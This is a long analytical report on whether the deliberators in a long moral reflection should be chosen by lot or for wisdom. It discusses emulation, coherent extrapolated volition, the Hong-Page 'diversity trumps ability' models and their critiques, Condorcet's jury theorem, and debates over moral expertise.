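# Choosing people by lot or choosing the wisest for long-term moral deliberation

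## The choice of deliberators and the proposals behind it

Several writers on the long-term future have proposed that humanity should work out what is worth valuing before it takes irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems. Most of them imagine humanity as a whole doing this work. If a small group does it instead, perhaps a hundred people out of several billion, the organisers need a rule for choosing the members before anyone deliberates. That rule may well affect the values the group arrives at. The organisers could hold a lottery, or they could look for the wisest people they can find, which in practice means philosophers, people of exceptional goodness, or people whose past judgements have turned out well.

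This report calls the hundred people the deliberators. How they should be chosen depends on whether expertise in ethics exists, on who could certify it if it does, and on legitimacy, which is a body's moral right to have its decision stand for everyone.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill are the best-known advocates of a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what is valuable before it acts irreversibly. Ord describes it in his book *The Precipice* (2020), in passages that the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes. He places it after humanity has secured itself against extinction and comparable disasters. Its aim is to settle which kind of future would be best. In Ord's account, people might find the true answer, if moral questions have true answers. Failing that, they might find the answer they would converge on under an ideal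 process of reflection. If even convergence is impossible, they should look for the answer that best reconciles the remaining views.

Estimates of how long this would take differ by a factor of thousands. The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopaedia entry on a site of the effective altruism movement, lists estimates of centuries or more from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. MacAskill has also pictured some ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. The entry also reports an objection from Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson that making humanity safe enough for this reflection would already require large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and the enhancement of minds, the same decisions that the reflection was meant to inform.

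Ord has in mind a messy process that runs through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, rather than a committee. He described it in a reply to the writer Wei Dai, in the discussion of Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, and warned that attempts to formalise it could raise the chance of getting stuck in traps. Another participant doubted that one person in a room, or even several hundred like-minded people, would converge on the right ethics, and credited past moral progress to the slow spread of ideas among people with different blind spots. A small group therefore needs a special justification, which is usually speed.

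### What emulation changes

An emulation is a working software copy of a particular person's brain. None exists today. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes in detail what a society of emulations might be like. Engineers would scan a brain, record the features and connections of its cells, and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. In the book's introduction, Hanson puts the typical emulation at about a thousand times human speed. At that rate, a century of thought would take about five weeks, and MacAskill's ten thousand years would take ten years. A group this fast could, in principle, report before the irreversible decisions have to be made, which would weaken Stocker and Hanson's objection.

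There is also pressure to keep the group small. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed, so the hardware that runs a hundred people at a thousand times human speed could instead run a hundred thousand people at ordinary speed. Getting an answer soon therefore means running fewer people at higher speed, and a task imagined for billions goes to a few.

A few emulations would do much less thinking than a whole population, however. Ten billion people over ten thousand years put in a hundred trillion person-years. A hundred emulations at a thousand times human speed put in a hundred thousand person-years per calendar year, and would need a billion years to catch up. Emulation reproduces the length of the long reflection but hardly any of its breadth, so it matters a great deal which hundred people are emulated. Dai thinks humanity's main problem is that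 people are bad at philosophy, do not notice how bad they are, and are easily led astray by plausible arguments, rather than that they lack time. Running their brains faster would not correct these faults. Hanson adds that minds grow inflexible with experience, so that after a few subjective centuries emulations can no longer compete with younger ones. Deliberators who ran for a subjective millennium might have stopped changing their minds long before the end.

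### A lottery or the wise

Sortition is the choice of people for a public task by lottery, and lottocracy is rule by bodies chosen this way. Epistocracy tends in the opposite direction, giving more power to those whom someone considers more knowledgeable or better at judging.

A plain lottery gives every candidate the same chance of being chosen. Its defenders say it would produce a group that resembles humanity, without anyone having to judge anyone else's wisdom. In a fair draw of a hundred people, a view held by half of humanity will usually get between 40 and 60 places. A view held by 3 per cent has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one place, but a view held by one person in a million has only about one chance in ten thousand. If the moral insight that matters is that rare, the lottery will almost certainly miss it. Some defenders claim more than resemblance, citing Lu Hong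 and Scott Page's diversity-trumps-ability result that, under stated conditions, a random group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the individually best.

Emulation makes it harder to keep the draw fair. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brains they copy. Many people would refuse a place on those terms, so those who accepted would be a random sample only of people willing to be scanned.

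The case for choosing philosophers rests on their skill. They know the arguments and the standard replies, and they have practice in finding hidden premises. Moral exemplars, or "saints", are people chosen for the exceptional goodness of their lives. They offer the motivation to do right when it requires sacrifice, and perhaps a greater awareness of other people's needs. Demonstrated good judges would be chosen for their record rather than their training or character, and that record is supposed to be evidence of abilities that nobody can observe directly. But a record has to be scored against outcomes, and it is unclear what would count as the outcome of a judgement about, say, the value of a life.

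These three forms of selection can lead to very different choices of people, but they all need a certifier, which is a person, body or test used to establish that someone is wise enough. They also all face what philosophers call the credentials problem, which is that people who are not moral experts seem unable to tell who is one.

### Who has proposed what

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) makes an early and direct argument against picking a wise few. It proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, specifies that the wishes are those of currently existing humans, and that they count to the extent that most people, improved in these ways, would want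 the same things. The AI predicts what people would conclude instead of having them deliberate. If possible, it does this without simulating anyone in such detail that the simulation is itself a person.

A reader, Samantha Atkins, suggested to Yudkowsky that the best vision of the future might belong to a rare individual or group, and that most people might come round to it once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that the AI can only recognise "wiser" by consulting somebody's present judgement of wisdom, so the standard has to come from people as they now are. If the programmers supply it, they are taking over the world by proxy. He pointed out that readers would object if al-Qaeda programmers told the AI to look to al-Qaeda's wise men. He also raised the possibility that our best people are not good enough. The AI would then have to extrapolate what they would think after more growth,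 and if it can do that for them, it might as well do it for everyone.

The last reply fails for a group of a hundred because it assumes that including everyone requires no extra resources, whereas the organisers of a small group must leave out nearly everyone. The reply about proxies still holds, and it favours a lottery, which excludes people without anyone judging them. Yudkowsky did, however, consider selecting a moral exemplar as a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. If humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out to be vile, one of his fallbacks was to start again from an imaginary civilisation of people in "the 99% niceness bracket".

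Hanson's book forecasts what happens if nobody sets a rule for selection, and makes no proposal about moral deliberation. Employers copy the workers who earn the most, and competition leaves most emulations as copies of about a thousand people. Hanson describes them as able, focused workaholics and compares them to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. A critic writing for Econlib (2016) thought the selection would go further and asked why the copies would not come from the most "robot-like" humans, humble workers with hardly any personal life. On either account, the selection shapes what the emulations are like but has nothing to do with moral judgement. Hanson does mention random juries of voters among the institutions that emulations might use, and he thinks that one vote per emulation would work badly. A lottery among emulations has a similar weakness, since a person with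 a thousand copies would have a thousand chances of being drawn. The organisers would have to draw from the original people instead.

The most recent of these proposals would select AIs for wisdom instead of people. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humanity should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and revise their values. Such systems, the blogger argues, could be more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and fast enough for a period of very rapid change. Designers would aim to give the AIs a virtuous character, and surveys would ask professional philosophers whether the AIs were better at philosophy than the best humans. The AIs would also have to make good low-stakes decisions first, such as running a company.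 The proposal therefore requires philosophical skill, exemplary character and demonstrated good judgement in the same candidate, and each of these is difficult to certify. To the worry that humans would lose their say, the blogger answers that voters already hand power to representatives, that on some plausible views the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them, and that humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided about the rest.

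None of these three works compares a lottery with selection for wisdom as ways to choose emulated deliberators. Yudkowsky weighs including everyone against choosing a wise few, Hanson predicts what a labour market would do, and Bentham's Bulldog weighs humans against AIs.

### Finding values or making them

Success for the deliberators could mean two things. On the discovery reading, they succeed if they find moral answers that hold independently of them. On the authorship reading, they are settling values on behalf of people who must be able to accept the result, and there is no further fact for them to get right.

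One exchange under Dai's essay is about this difference. A commenter compared reflection to finding the prime factors of a 2048-bit number, where the right answer does not depend on your procedure, so you may stop at a wrong one however carefully you proceed. Another replied that on a broadly Humean view of ethics, the output of the procedure *is* the goal. Ethics also lacks a test like division, which lets anyone check a proposed factor without trusting the person who found it.

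Take the question of how much the welfare of animals should count. Bentham's Bulldog holds that wild animals suffer in enormous numbers, that strong arguments support taking their interests into account, and that most people ignore them because they have never thought about the matter. Suppose this is right, and suppose the discovery reading is too. A hundred people drawn by lot would then start with the common error, and their deliberation would have to undo it. A hundred philosophers who had worked on the problem might start much closer to the truth. (They might also share a mistake that comes with the training, and then the random group would do better.)

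On the authorship reading, the same two groups compare differently. If the philosophers conclude that the suffering of wild animals outweighs nearly every human concern, and most of humanity hears their reasons but cannot accept the conclusion, there is no fact to vindicate the philosophers. They have replaced other people's values with their own. The lottery, which looked poor on the previous reading, now looks like the better rule, though neither rule could select the animals themselves. A random sample that has deliberated for subjective centuries may also have drifted as far from the public as any philosopher, so the lottery is not automatically better. Skill still has value on this reading. The same blogger's *For A Deep Reflection* points out that one can think careful thought helps in making something beautiful without thinking beauty is objective.

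The proposals differ on whether deliberation discovers the moral answer or creates it, and some include both views. In Ord's proposal, reaching the true answer is discovery, conciliation is authorship, and convergence falls somewhere between. Yudkowsky thought a grand unifying moral theory quite unlikely and expected humanity to find the answer "by making the decision". He therefore left it to the majority of extrapolated humanity whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, though he also listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that might one day horrify us. Bentham's Bulldog says that AIs should follow the moral facts if there are any. If there are none, they should act as though a parliament were deciding, with seats in proportion to the theories that humans would hold after ideal reflection. A random sample of humanity is a much better guide to those proportions than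 a panel of philosophers.

### What evidence could settle

Nobody can directly test whether people chosen by lot or the wisest would do better at long-term moral deliberation, so all the evidence is indirect. Mathematical models can establish the conditions under which a random group outperforms a group of the best, but whether moral questions meet those conditions is a separate question. Philosophical argument has to address whether moral expertise is possible and recognisable, and whether having it would give anyone a right to decide for the rest, which David Estlund denies. It also has to address whether bodies drawn by lot have a better claim, as Alexander Guerrero's defence of lottocracy suggests.

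Experiments on professional philosophers can test whether training protects moral judgement from irrelevant influences. Biographies, studies of how ethicists behave and scores for past predictions can help show whether goodness and good judgement leave evidence that a certifier could use. Citizens' assemblies and ethics committees are the closest existing examples of such deliberation, since they are real groups working on moral questions, but they sit only for days or months. Surveys measure perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a body's decision as rightful, but people may accept a decision from a body that doesn't deserve it. Historical rules that mixed lots with selection can show whether the two work together and whether the mixture made a body harder to capture.

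## Mathematical models: when a random group beats a group of the best

The best-known argument that a lottery could produce a better group, as well as a fairer one, comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's paper *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). The paper contains a computer simulation and a theorem that Hong and Page offer to explain its results. People often cite the two together under the slogan "diversity trumps ability", but the simulation and the theorem have different weaknesses. The slogan refers to cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people search for answers. Everyone in these models agrees on what counts as a good answer.

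### The simulation step by step

Hong and Page represent a problem as a ring of 2,000 points. Each point is a possible answer, and its height, a random whole number from 1 to 100, measures how good the answer is. Neighbouring heights are unrelated, so an excellent answer can be next to a terrible one.

A problem solver is an ordered list of three different step sizes, each between 1 and 12, which makes 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, trace the path of the solver (3, 8, 2) from point 1,987. It checks three points ahead, finds that 1,990 is lower and stays where it is. It then checks eight points ahead, finds that 1,995 is higher and moves there. From 1,995 it checks two, three and eight points ahead in turn, the last of which is point 3 because the points form a ring. All three are lower, so it stops at 1,995, at height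 82.

A solver's individual score is its average stopping height across all 2,000 starting points. The nine solvers with the highest scores form the "best" group, and nine drawn by lot from all 1,320 form the random group. In each group, the first member climbs until it can find nothing higher, the second continues from there, and the members keep taking turns until none of the nine can find a higher point. The group's score is also its average stopping height across all starting points.

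Hong and Page used groups of ten. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with groups of nine on 1,000 random landscapes. The random groups averaged 94.82 and the groups of the best averaged 92.53. The random group scored higher in 97.6 per cent of the runs, so the advantage is very reliable but small, at roughly 2 per cent.

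A random group can beat a group of the best because the best solvers resemble each other. On one of the landscapes that Grim and colleagues list, all nine of the best solvers use the step sizes 4 and 12, and together they have only five of the twelve possible sizes. Nine solvers drawn at random have about eleven on average. A group gets stuck when none of its step sizes leads to higher ground, which happens much sooner with five sizes than with eleven.

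### Four answers and three solvers

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example of the theorem small enough to work by hand, with four possible answers and three solvers. Each solver is a fixed rule that takes an answer and returns one at least as good.

| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns | Solver 3 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
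| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Starting once from each answer, solver 1 ends at b, b, d and d, for an average of (1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4. Solvers 2 and 3 each average 11/16, so solver 1 is the best individual.

When the solvers work in pairs, two copies of solver 1 still average 3/4, because the second copy gets stuck wherever the first one did. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d, so they average 1. From a, for example, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 moves to c, and solver 1 finishes at d. Solvers 2 and 3 get from a or b as far as c, where neither can move, so they average (3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1)/4 = 13/16. This pair leaves out the best solver and still beats any number of copies of it. A different partner helps only if it can move where the other solver is stuck. Solvers 1 and 3 average only 3/4, because solver 3 has no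 move that solver 1 lacks.

The theorem draws its groups from an unlimited supply of duplicates of each solver, so "the best two" means solver 1 twice. If each solver exists only once, the best two are solver 1 and one of the tied runners-up. When a coin toss decides between the runners-up, this pair averages 7/8 (0.875), while a random pair of different solvers averages about 0.85. Without duplicates, then, choosing the best is slightly better in this example.

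### Disputes over the theorem

Hong and Page's theorem states that a random group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the individually best if the group and the pool of candidates are both large enough and four main conditions hold. The conditions are that no solver ever makes an answer worse; that every solver fails to reach the best answer from at least one starting point; that for every answer short of the best, some solver can move on from it; and that one solver has the highest individual score.

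In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), published in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out that this result is false as stated. If two answers have the same value, solvers can move back and forth between them without improving anything. She built a case with three solvers in which the whole group does no better than its best member. The theorem can be repaired by requiring that no two answers have equal value, but she argued that the repaired version is trivial, and illustrated this with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, with solver 1 the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six kinds of solver, who together always find the best answer. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and the best fifty solvers are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of solver 1. Since copies add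 nothing, this group sometimes fails. In her view, the theorem establishes only that everyone together beats one person alone, under conditions that already guarantee that everyone together succeeds and one person alone does not.

Thompson is right about the theorem's content, and its implications for hiring or choosing deliberators are modest. Hong and Page ask whether an organisation with 1,000 applicants should hire the twenty with the highest test scores or twenty chosen at random. Romaniega points out that the theorem instead compares the single best applicant with a group large enough to include whoever is needed to outperform that person.

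Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that Thompson does not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. This reply has some merit, because a theorem that follows easily from its assumptions can still draw attention to a possibility that people had overlooked, in this case that a group's ability is more than the sum of its members' abilities. But triviality becomes a problem when someone cites the theorem as evidence about real groups, as Page did when he called the claim as true as 1 + 1 = 2. The theorem guarantees its conclusion only for groups that meet its conditions.

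The simulation is harder to dismiss because its nine best solvers are all different, rather than copies of one solver, and they still lose to the random group. It also does not depend on the theorem. Thompson observed that the theorem's conditions fail if the highest point is not within reach of the second highest, because every solver then gets stuck at the second highest. This is nearly always the case in the version she examined, which uses a ring of 2,000 points and steps of at most 20.

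Thompson objected that the simulation demonstrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have exploited for decades, rather than those of diversity. She reasoned that if diversity explained the result, a group built to be as diverse as possible should do better still. She built such groups, and they scored below the median of 200 random ones. Kuehn, otherwise a critic of Thompson, thinks her discussion of randomness has considerable value.

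The test's result depends on how diversity is measured, though. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure, which compares two solvers position by position. By that measure, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are maximally different, although both have the same three step sizes. Grim and colleagues instead measured coverage, the number of available step sizes that a group's members have between them. Groups built for maximum coverage, with no randomness in their selection, clearly outperformed random groups. Daniel Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), as Grim and colleagues summarise it, also shows that diverse groups are stronger than random ones, using other measures of diversity.

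Coverage is therefore the better explanation, but it only partly supports using a lottery. A random group does well because it happens to cover most of the methods. Organisers who knew which methods were relevant could do better by deliberately choosing people who use them, but they would need someone to certify the methods, which a lottery does not require.

Romaniega goes further than Thompson, listing eleven assumptions the theorem depends on, several of which popular accounts omit. The assumption about copies implies that a million Einsteins would achieve no more than one. Real copies of Einstein could divide up the work or continue where another had stopped. This matters for emulated deliberators, who could in practice be copied exactly. A hundred emulations of one person would start with the same blind spots, but they could read different things, specialise and argue with each other,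 so they would not behave like a hundred copies of a fixed rule.

Romaniega also proves a rival theorem, in which ability beats diversity. The members of one group never make an answer worse, and they agree on how to handle many of the possible answers. In the other group, someone has a different proposal for almost every answer, but the members are very slightly less able. The theorem allows disagreement to produce deadlock, which the original theorem excludes, and the abler group performs better. Romaniega claims no social relevance for it. It shows that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion, but not whether the original assumptions or his own better describe any real group.

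Weymark (2015), in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*, examines yes-or-no questions, for which the theorem's conditions contradict each other. Some solver must be able to leave the wrong answer, and with only two answers, that means moving to the right one. A solver who always does this, and never leaves the right answer, never fails, but the theorem requires every solver to fail sometimes. The theorem therefore does not apply to a panel that must simply permit or forbid a practice. It might still apply to deliberators who have to work out a whole set of values, where the number of possible answers is enormous. Weymark also warns that the informal versions of the theorem that circulate among democratic theorists are inaccurate and have misled some of its critics. Duijf has built a different model for yes-or-no questions, in which members exchange evidence that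 may be complex or misleading. This is arguably closer to how people argue about ethics.

### When skill carries over from one problem to the next

The solvers who ranked "best" individually in the original simulation were mostly lucky, not experts in the ordinary sense. An expert on fuel economy who judges this year's cars well should also judge next year's well. On Hong and Page's landscapes, the heights are random, so a solver who excels on one ring is no more likely than any other to excel on the next. Holman and colleagues found that even within one ring, a solver's score on the first half explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in scores on the second half.

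To make skill possible, Grim, Holman and their colleagues smoothed the landscape. They set random heights only at certain points and joined these with straight slopes. The smoothing factor is roughly the average distance between those points. Skill appears even at low smoothing factors. At a factor of 1, performance on one half of the ring explains about 60 per cent of the variation on the other half, and at factors from 2 to 20 it explains 85 to 92 per cent.

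With other settings unchanged, Grim and colleagues found that the original result reverses as smoothing increases. Random groups win below a smoothing factor of 4, and groups of the best win above it. At a factor of 6, nearly all of the best solvers combine a step of 1, which climbs any slope to its top, with a step of 12, which gives the best chance of crossing a valley. The margin at that factor is again small, with groups of the best averaging 0.760 and random groups 0.756 on a scale that runs to 1.

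Grim and colleagues suggest that diverse groups beat groups of top performers only where it is doubtful that the top performers are experts at all. Holman and colleagues' results fit this less well. At smoothing factors of 2 and 3, skill already carries over strongly from one problem to another, yet random groups still win. Real expertise is apparently not enough for the experts' group to win, because experts who share one good method still get stuck in the same places.

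Other changes bring the random group's advantage back on smoother landscapes. One is a larger pool of methods. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best groups win if step sizes run from 1 to 12, but random groups win if they run from 1 to 24. As a rough rule, random groups do better once the number of available step sizes reaches about three times the smoothing factor. They also do better in a tournament than in a relay. In a tournament, all nine members make a proposal at the same time and the group adopts the highest. In groups of three, the best win under most settings, but random groups do better with six members and better still with nine.

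None of these studies tested a group of a hundred, so their figures do not transfer directly to the deliberators. The trends mostly favour a lottery, since a hundred people who discuss freely are closer to a large tournament than to a relay of three. The size of the candidate pool also favours a lottery. Page notes that if there are only fifteen candidates, the best ten should outperform a random ten, because any ten of the fifteen will be varied. But if organisers choose a hundred people out of several billion by a single standard of excellence, those people may be very similar.

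Holman and colleagues also tested groups that combined the best solvers with random ones. On the original landscapes, groups of nine with at least six random members did about equally well. Performance fell steadily as more of the best solvers replaced random ones, and the group made up entirely of the best came last. Yet adding one of the best solvers to an otherwise random group never made it worse, at any smoothing factor. On smoother landscapes with a relay, the strongest groups consisted mainly of the best solvers, with one or two random members. In tournaments on smoother landscapes, mixed groups beat both all-random groups and groups of only the best. The results for mixed groups may be the most useful from these models to organisers who do not know what kind of problem they face. A mixed group is rarely far from the best choice, though someone must still identify the experts.

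### From the model to random selection

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has made the most ambitious use of Hong and Page's work. Her 2012 paper, *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, argues that a democracy's collective intelligence depends more on its members' cognitive diversity than on their individual ability. In *Democratic Reason*, she extends this argument to group size, writing that "more is bound to be smarter" if including more people adds to this diversity and everything else stays equal.

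When a whole population cannot deliberate together, Landemore recommends choosing representatives at random. She argues that nobody can predict which problems a political body will face over the coming decades, so nobody can say which ways of thinking it will need. For the same reason, she rejects deliberately over-representing people who think in unusual ways. A random sample reproduces the variety of the population without requiring anyone to guess which parts of it will be useful.

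This would seem to suit a long moral deliberation, since its agenda is even more open than a parliament's. But the argument from numbers assumes that you can add people without removing anyone, and in a group limited to a hundred, each person included takes a place from someone else. A draw of a hundred will also miss the rarest ways of thinking. Landemore's argument shows why it would be hard to know which rare thinkers to include, but not that leaving nearly all of them out is harmless.

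Her critics doubt the step from the model to politics. *Democracy isn't that smart* (2017) traces how heavily her case depends on Hong and Page. Romaniega draws the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. If nobody knows what problems are coming, he argues, it would be prudent to choose people competent enough to handle whatever arrives, which would support a form of epistocracy. His argument assumes that general competence helps with unforeseen problems, while hers assumes that it matters less than variety. The simulations support her on random landscapes and often support him on smooth ones. Holman and colleagues therefore consider the model relevant to political theory but not an unqualified argument for democracy. In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, Barrett (2025) argues that critics have been too quick to call the theorem irrelevant to real democracies.

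### Condorcet's jury theorem

Landemore's model of democracy combines deliberation with majority voting. The classic result about majority voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each member has the same chance of being right and errs independently of the others. If that chance is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member's chance is below one half, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

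A group of 101 members who are each right 55 per cent of the time has a correct majority about 84 per cent of the time. If each member is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is correct about 16 per cent of the time. When most people share a mistake about a moral question, a large random group would almost certainly reach the wrong verdict.

Condorcet's theorem supports larger groups, and people often cite it in favour of the many against the few. But the number of deliberators is already fixed, and a group of a given size does better when its members are more competent. If the organisers could find 101 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Even the majority of nine people who are each right 70 per cent of the time would be right about 90 per cent of the time, which is better than the 101 at 55 per cent.

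All these figures assume that people make errors independently, and this assumption is weakest for a selected panel. If the 101 more competent people had all studied with the same teachers and answered every question by the same reasoning, they would be right or wrong together, and the panel would be correct only 60 per cent of the time. The 101 less competent but independent people would do far better, at 84 per cent. Real groups fall between these extremes, and even a random sample of humanity has some errors in common, since people share cultures, biases and sources of information. This is one reason to doubt that very large groups would be almost certain to be right, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry calls untenable even as an idealisation. Centuries of deliberation would probably make the problem worse, because people who talk to each other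 for that long stop making independent errors.

### Do moral questions fit the models?

In Hong and Page's model, all the solvers rank the possible answers in the same order, and each recognises a better answer when another solver reaches it. These assumptions are reasonable for a team designing an engine, whose members can test whether a new design uses less fuel, but much less reasonable in ethics, where people often disagree about which of two answers is better.

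In the example with four answers, the pair's advantage depends on a common ranking. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reached d, and averaged 1. Now suppose that solver 1 thinks b is better than c, and that the pair moves only when both agree. From a, solver 1 gets to b, solver 2 proposes c, solver 1 objects, and they stay at b. They also stay at b if they start there, but from c they still reach d. The pair's average falls to 3/4, the same as solver 1's alone, so this one disagreement about values removes the whole benefit of cognitive diversity.

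A group could avoid such deadlocks by voting, but then it would adopt whatever the majority considers better. If a lottery draws ninety people who consider the suffering of wild animals unimportant and ten who consider it a catastrophe, the ninety will win the vote whether or not they are right. Choosing the wisest does not solve this problem, because philosophers disagree about values too. A panel drawn from a single school of thought would avoid deadlock only because whoever chose its members had settled the dispute in advance.

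The ability to recognize a better answer matters just as much. Hong and Page in effect give all their solvers a check as simple as the division that confirms a prime factor. Weak members of a random group can then do no harm, because the others ignore any proposal that is not an improvement. Landemore relies on this when she claims, in a passage Romaniega quotes, that an uninformed voice will at most delay the conclusion of a deliberation. Ethics lacks this check, so a persuasive speaker can lead the group to a worse answer, and a greater variety of speakers creates more opportunities for this. If ethics had such a check, the credentials problem would mostly disappear, because people could test a supposed expert's proposals themselves.

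Some of the model's other features also fit long moral deliberation badly. Its solvers never accept a worse answer temporarily to reach a better one later, although moral reform may well require that. They also never learn new step sizes, and the best solvers lose because they lack certain ones. Deliberators with centuries to work could study each other's methods, so a panel of philosophers might acquire much of the variety it lacked at first. A random group might lose the variety that justified it if the same process led all its members to think alike.

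On the authorship reading, the landscape has no heights until people have settled their values, so the models cannot rank one group above another. On the discovery reading they can, but only if someone knows what kind of landscape ethics is. If being right about promises gives a person no advantage with questions about animals or future generations, moral problems resemble the original random rings, nobody is a moral expert in any useful sense, and the case for a lottery is stronger. If moral skill does carry over from one question to another, the landscape is smoother, and the better choice depends on how many different methods the subject requires and how the group discusses. Simulations cannot determine whether moral skill carries over, because whoever builds one has to decide in advance how smooth to make the landscape.

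## Philosophical arguments: whether there are moral experts and whether others could recognise them

Philosophers call the moral skill that the models could only assume "moral expertise", but they use the term for four different things, and a person can have any one of them without the other three.

### Four things called moral expertise

Some philosophers use "moral expertise" to mean knowledge of moral theories, such as those of Kant and the utilitarians, and of their critics' replies. Others use it to mean skill in reasoning, which includes finding hidden premises and contradictions. It can also mean reaching the correct verdict about what someone should do more often than most people would. Or it can mean living well, and doing what is right even when it goes against one's own interests.

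Knowing moral theory, arguing well, judging cases well and behaving well do not always go together. A historian of ethics may know every theory, yet reason poorly, misjudge cases and treat colleagues badly. A barrister may be able to find the flaws in any moral argument without having read Kant, and do so for whichever side pays. An experienced nurse may see which treatment is right for a dying patient without being able to explain why, and still neglect her own family. Someone who has faced few hard choices may be honest and generous, but have no idea what to do when honesty would hurt a friend.

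Some philosophers doubt that these abilities are so separate in practice. In *Beyond All-or-Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise*, Niv (2021) describes the dominant view as being that philosophers understand moral problems better than other people but are no better at judging what is right. Niv finds this inconsistent, because someone who understands a problem better should, other things being equal, judge it better too. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, holds that nobody can be a moral expert without knowing moral theory. Clinical ethicists, who advise hospitals on difficult cases, appear to manage without settling whether a correct moral theory lies behind their advice. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, which describes one clinical ethics department, argues that their competence does not depend on the answer. Daily Nous' *Immoral Moral Philosophers* raises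 the possibility that living by a principle also teaches a person something about it, since only those who follow it know what following it is like.

Organisers who choose philosophers select for theory and reasoning, and those who choose moral exemplars select for living well. But deliberators most need the ability to judge rightly, and the other abilities matter to the extent that they improve judgement or are evidence of it.

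### Singer's case for expertise

The best-known defence of moral expertise is Peter Singer's short article *Moral Experts* (1972). Many leading philosophers of the time denied that their subject could guide conduct. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and cannot be true or false. Singer (2015) notes in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* that C. D. Broad compared ethical theory to the mathematics of a golf ball's flight, which does not teach anyone to play golf. Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it, so it is not really a case of knowing, and an honest man is not an expert at anything.

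Singer replied that honesty seems simple only until it conflicts with something else. If a wealthy man overpays you, should you tell him, or give the money to famine relief? Answering that takes thought as well as concern for what is right. In another of Singer's examples, someone who wonders whether it is right to eat meat needs facts about how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, and what giving up meat would do to human health and the food supply. The person must then decide which facts are relevant, combine them with a moral position, and guard against the bias of wanting to eat meat. Singer concluded that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time, should reach a "soundly based conclusion" more often than someone who lacks these advantages.

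Singer's argument is persuasive up to a point, but a soundly based conclusion can still be wrong. Two careful people who start from different moral positions can each carry out every step and end up disagreeing. The argument also supports training the deliberators at least as strongly as it supports choosing philosophers, who already have the training. Organisers could give anyone time and information, and emulated deliberators would have plenty of both. Philosophers' distinctive advantage is that they know the concepts and arguments, but most people could presumably learn these in a few subjective years.

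### Common sense and disagreement

David Archard disagrees with Singer. In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011), he argues that modern moral philosophy bases even its most developed theories on common-sense morality, the basic precepts by which ordinary people already regulate their lives. Philosophers therefore have no separate source of moral knowledge. He allows that philosophers alone may be able to develop these precepts into a full set of judgements, but thinks that autonomy and democracy give philosophers reasons not to want other people to defer to them. He rejects four familiar arguments for scepticism about moral expertise: that moral philosophers disagree too much, that nobody has a clear way to identify experts, that ethics lacks the objectivity expertise requires, and that ordinary people do not follow moral experts' advice.

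Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, claims to refute this argument. The argument does have a gap, because two people can start from the same precepts and differ greatly in how well they work out the consequences. Singer's 2015 lecture gives the example of Henry Sidgwick, who began with common-sense morality and concluded that it needed utilitarianism to supplement and support it. Singer's own best-known argument works similarly. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but do not condemn people who fail to save distant children at a similar cost. Few people make this comparison for themselves, though anyone can understand it once someone else has made it.

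Archard gives too little weight to the argument from disagreement, which he rejects. If philosophical training made people reliable judges, philosophers should tend to reach the same answers, yet surveys of the profession show that they remain divided on many central questions. If a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and philosophers divide evenly between them, a philosopher picked at random is no more likely to be right than a coin toss.

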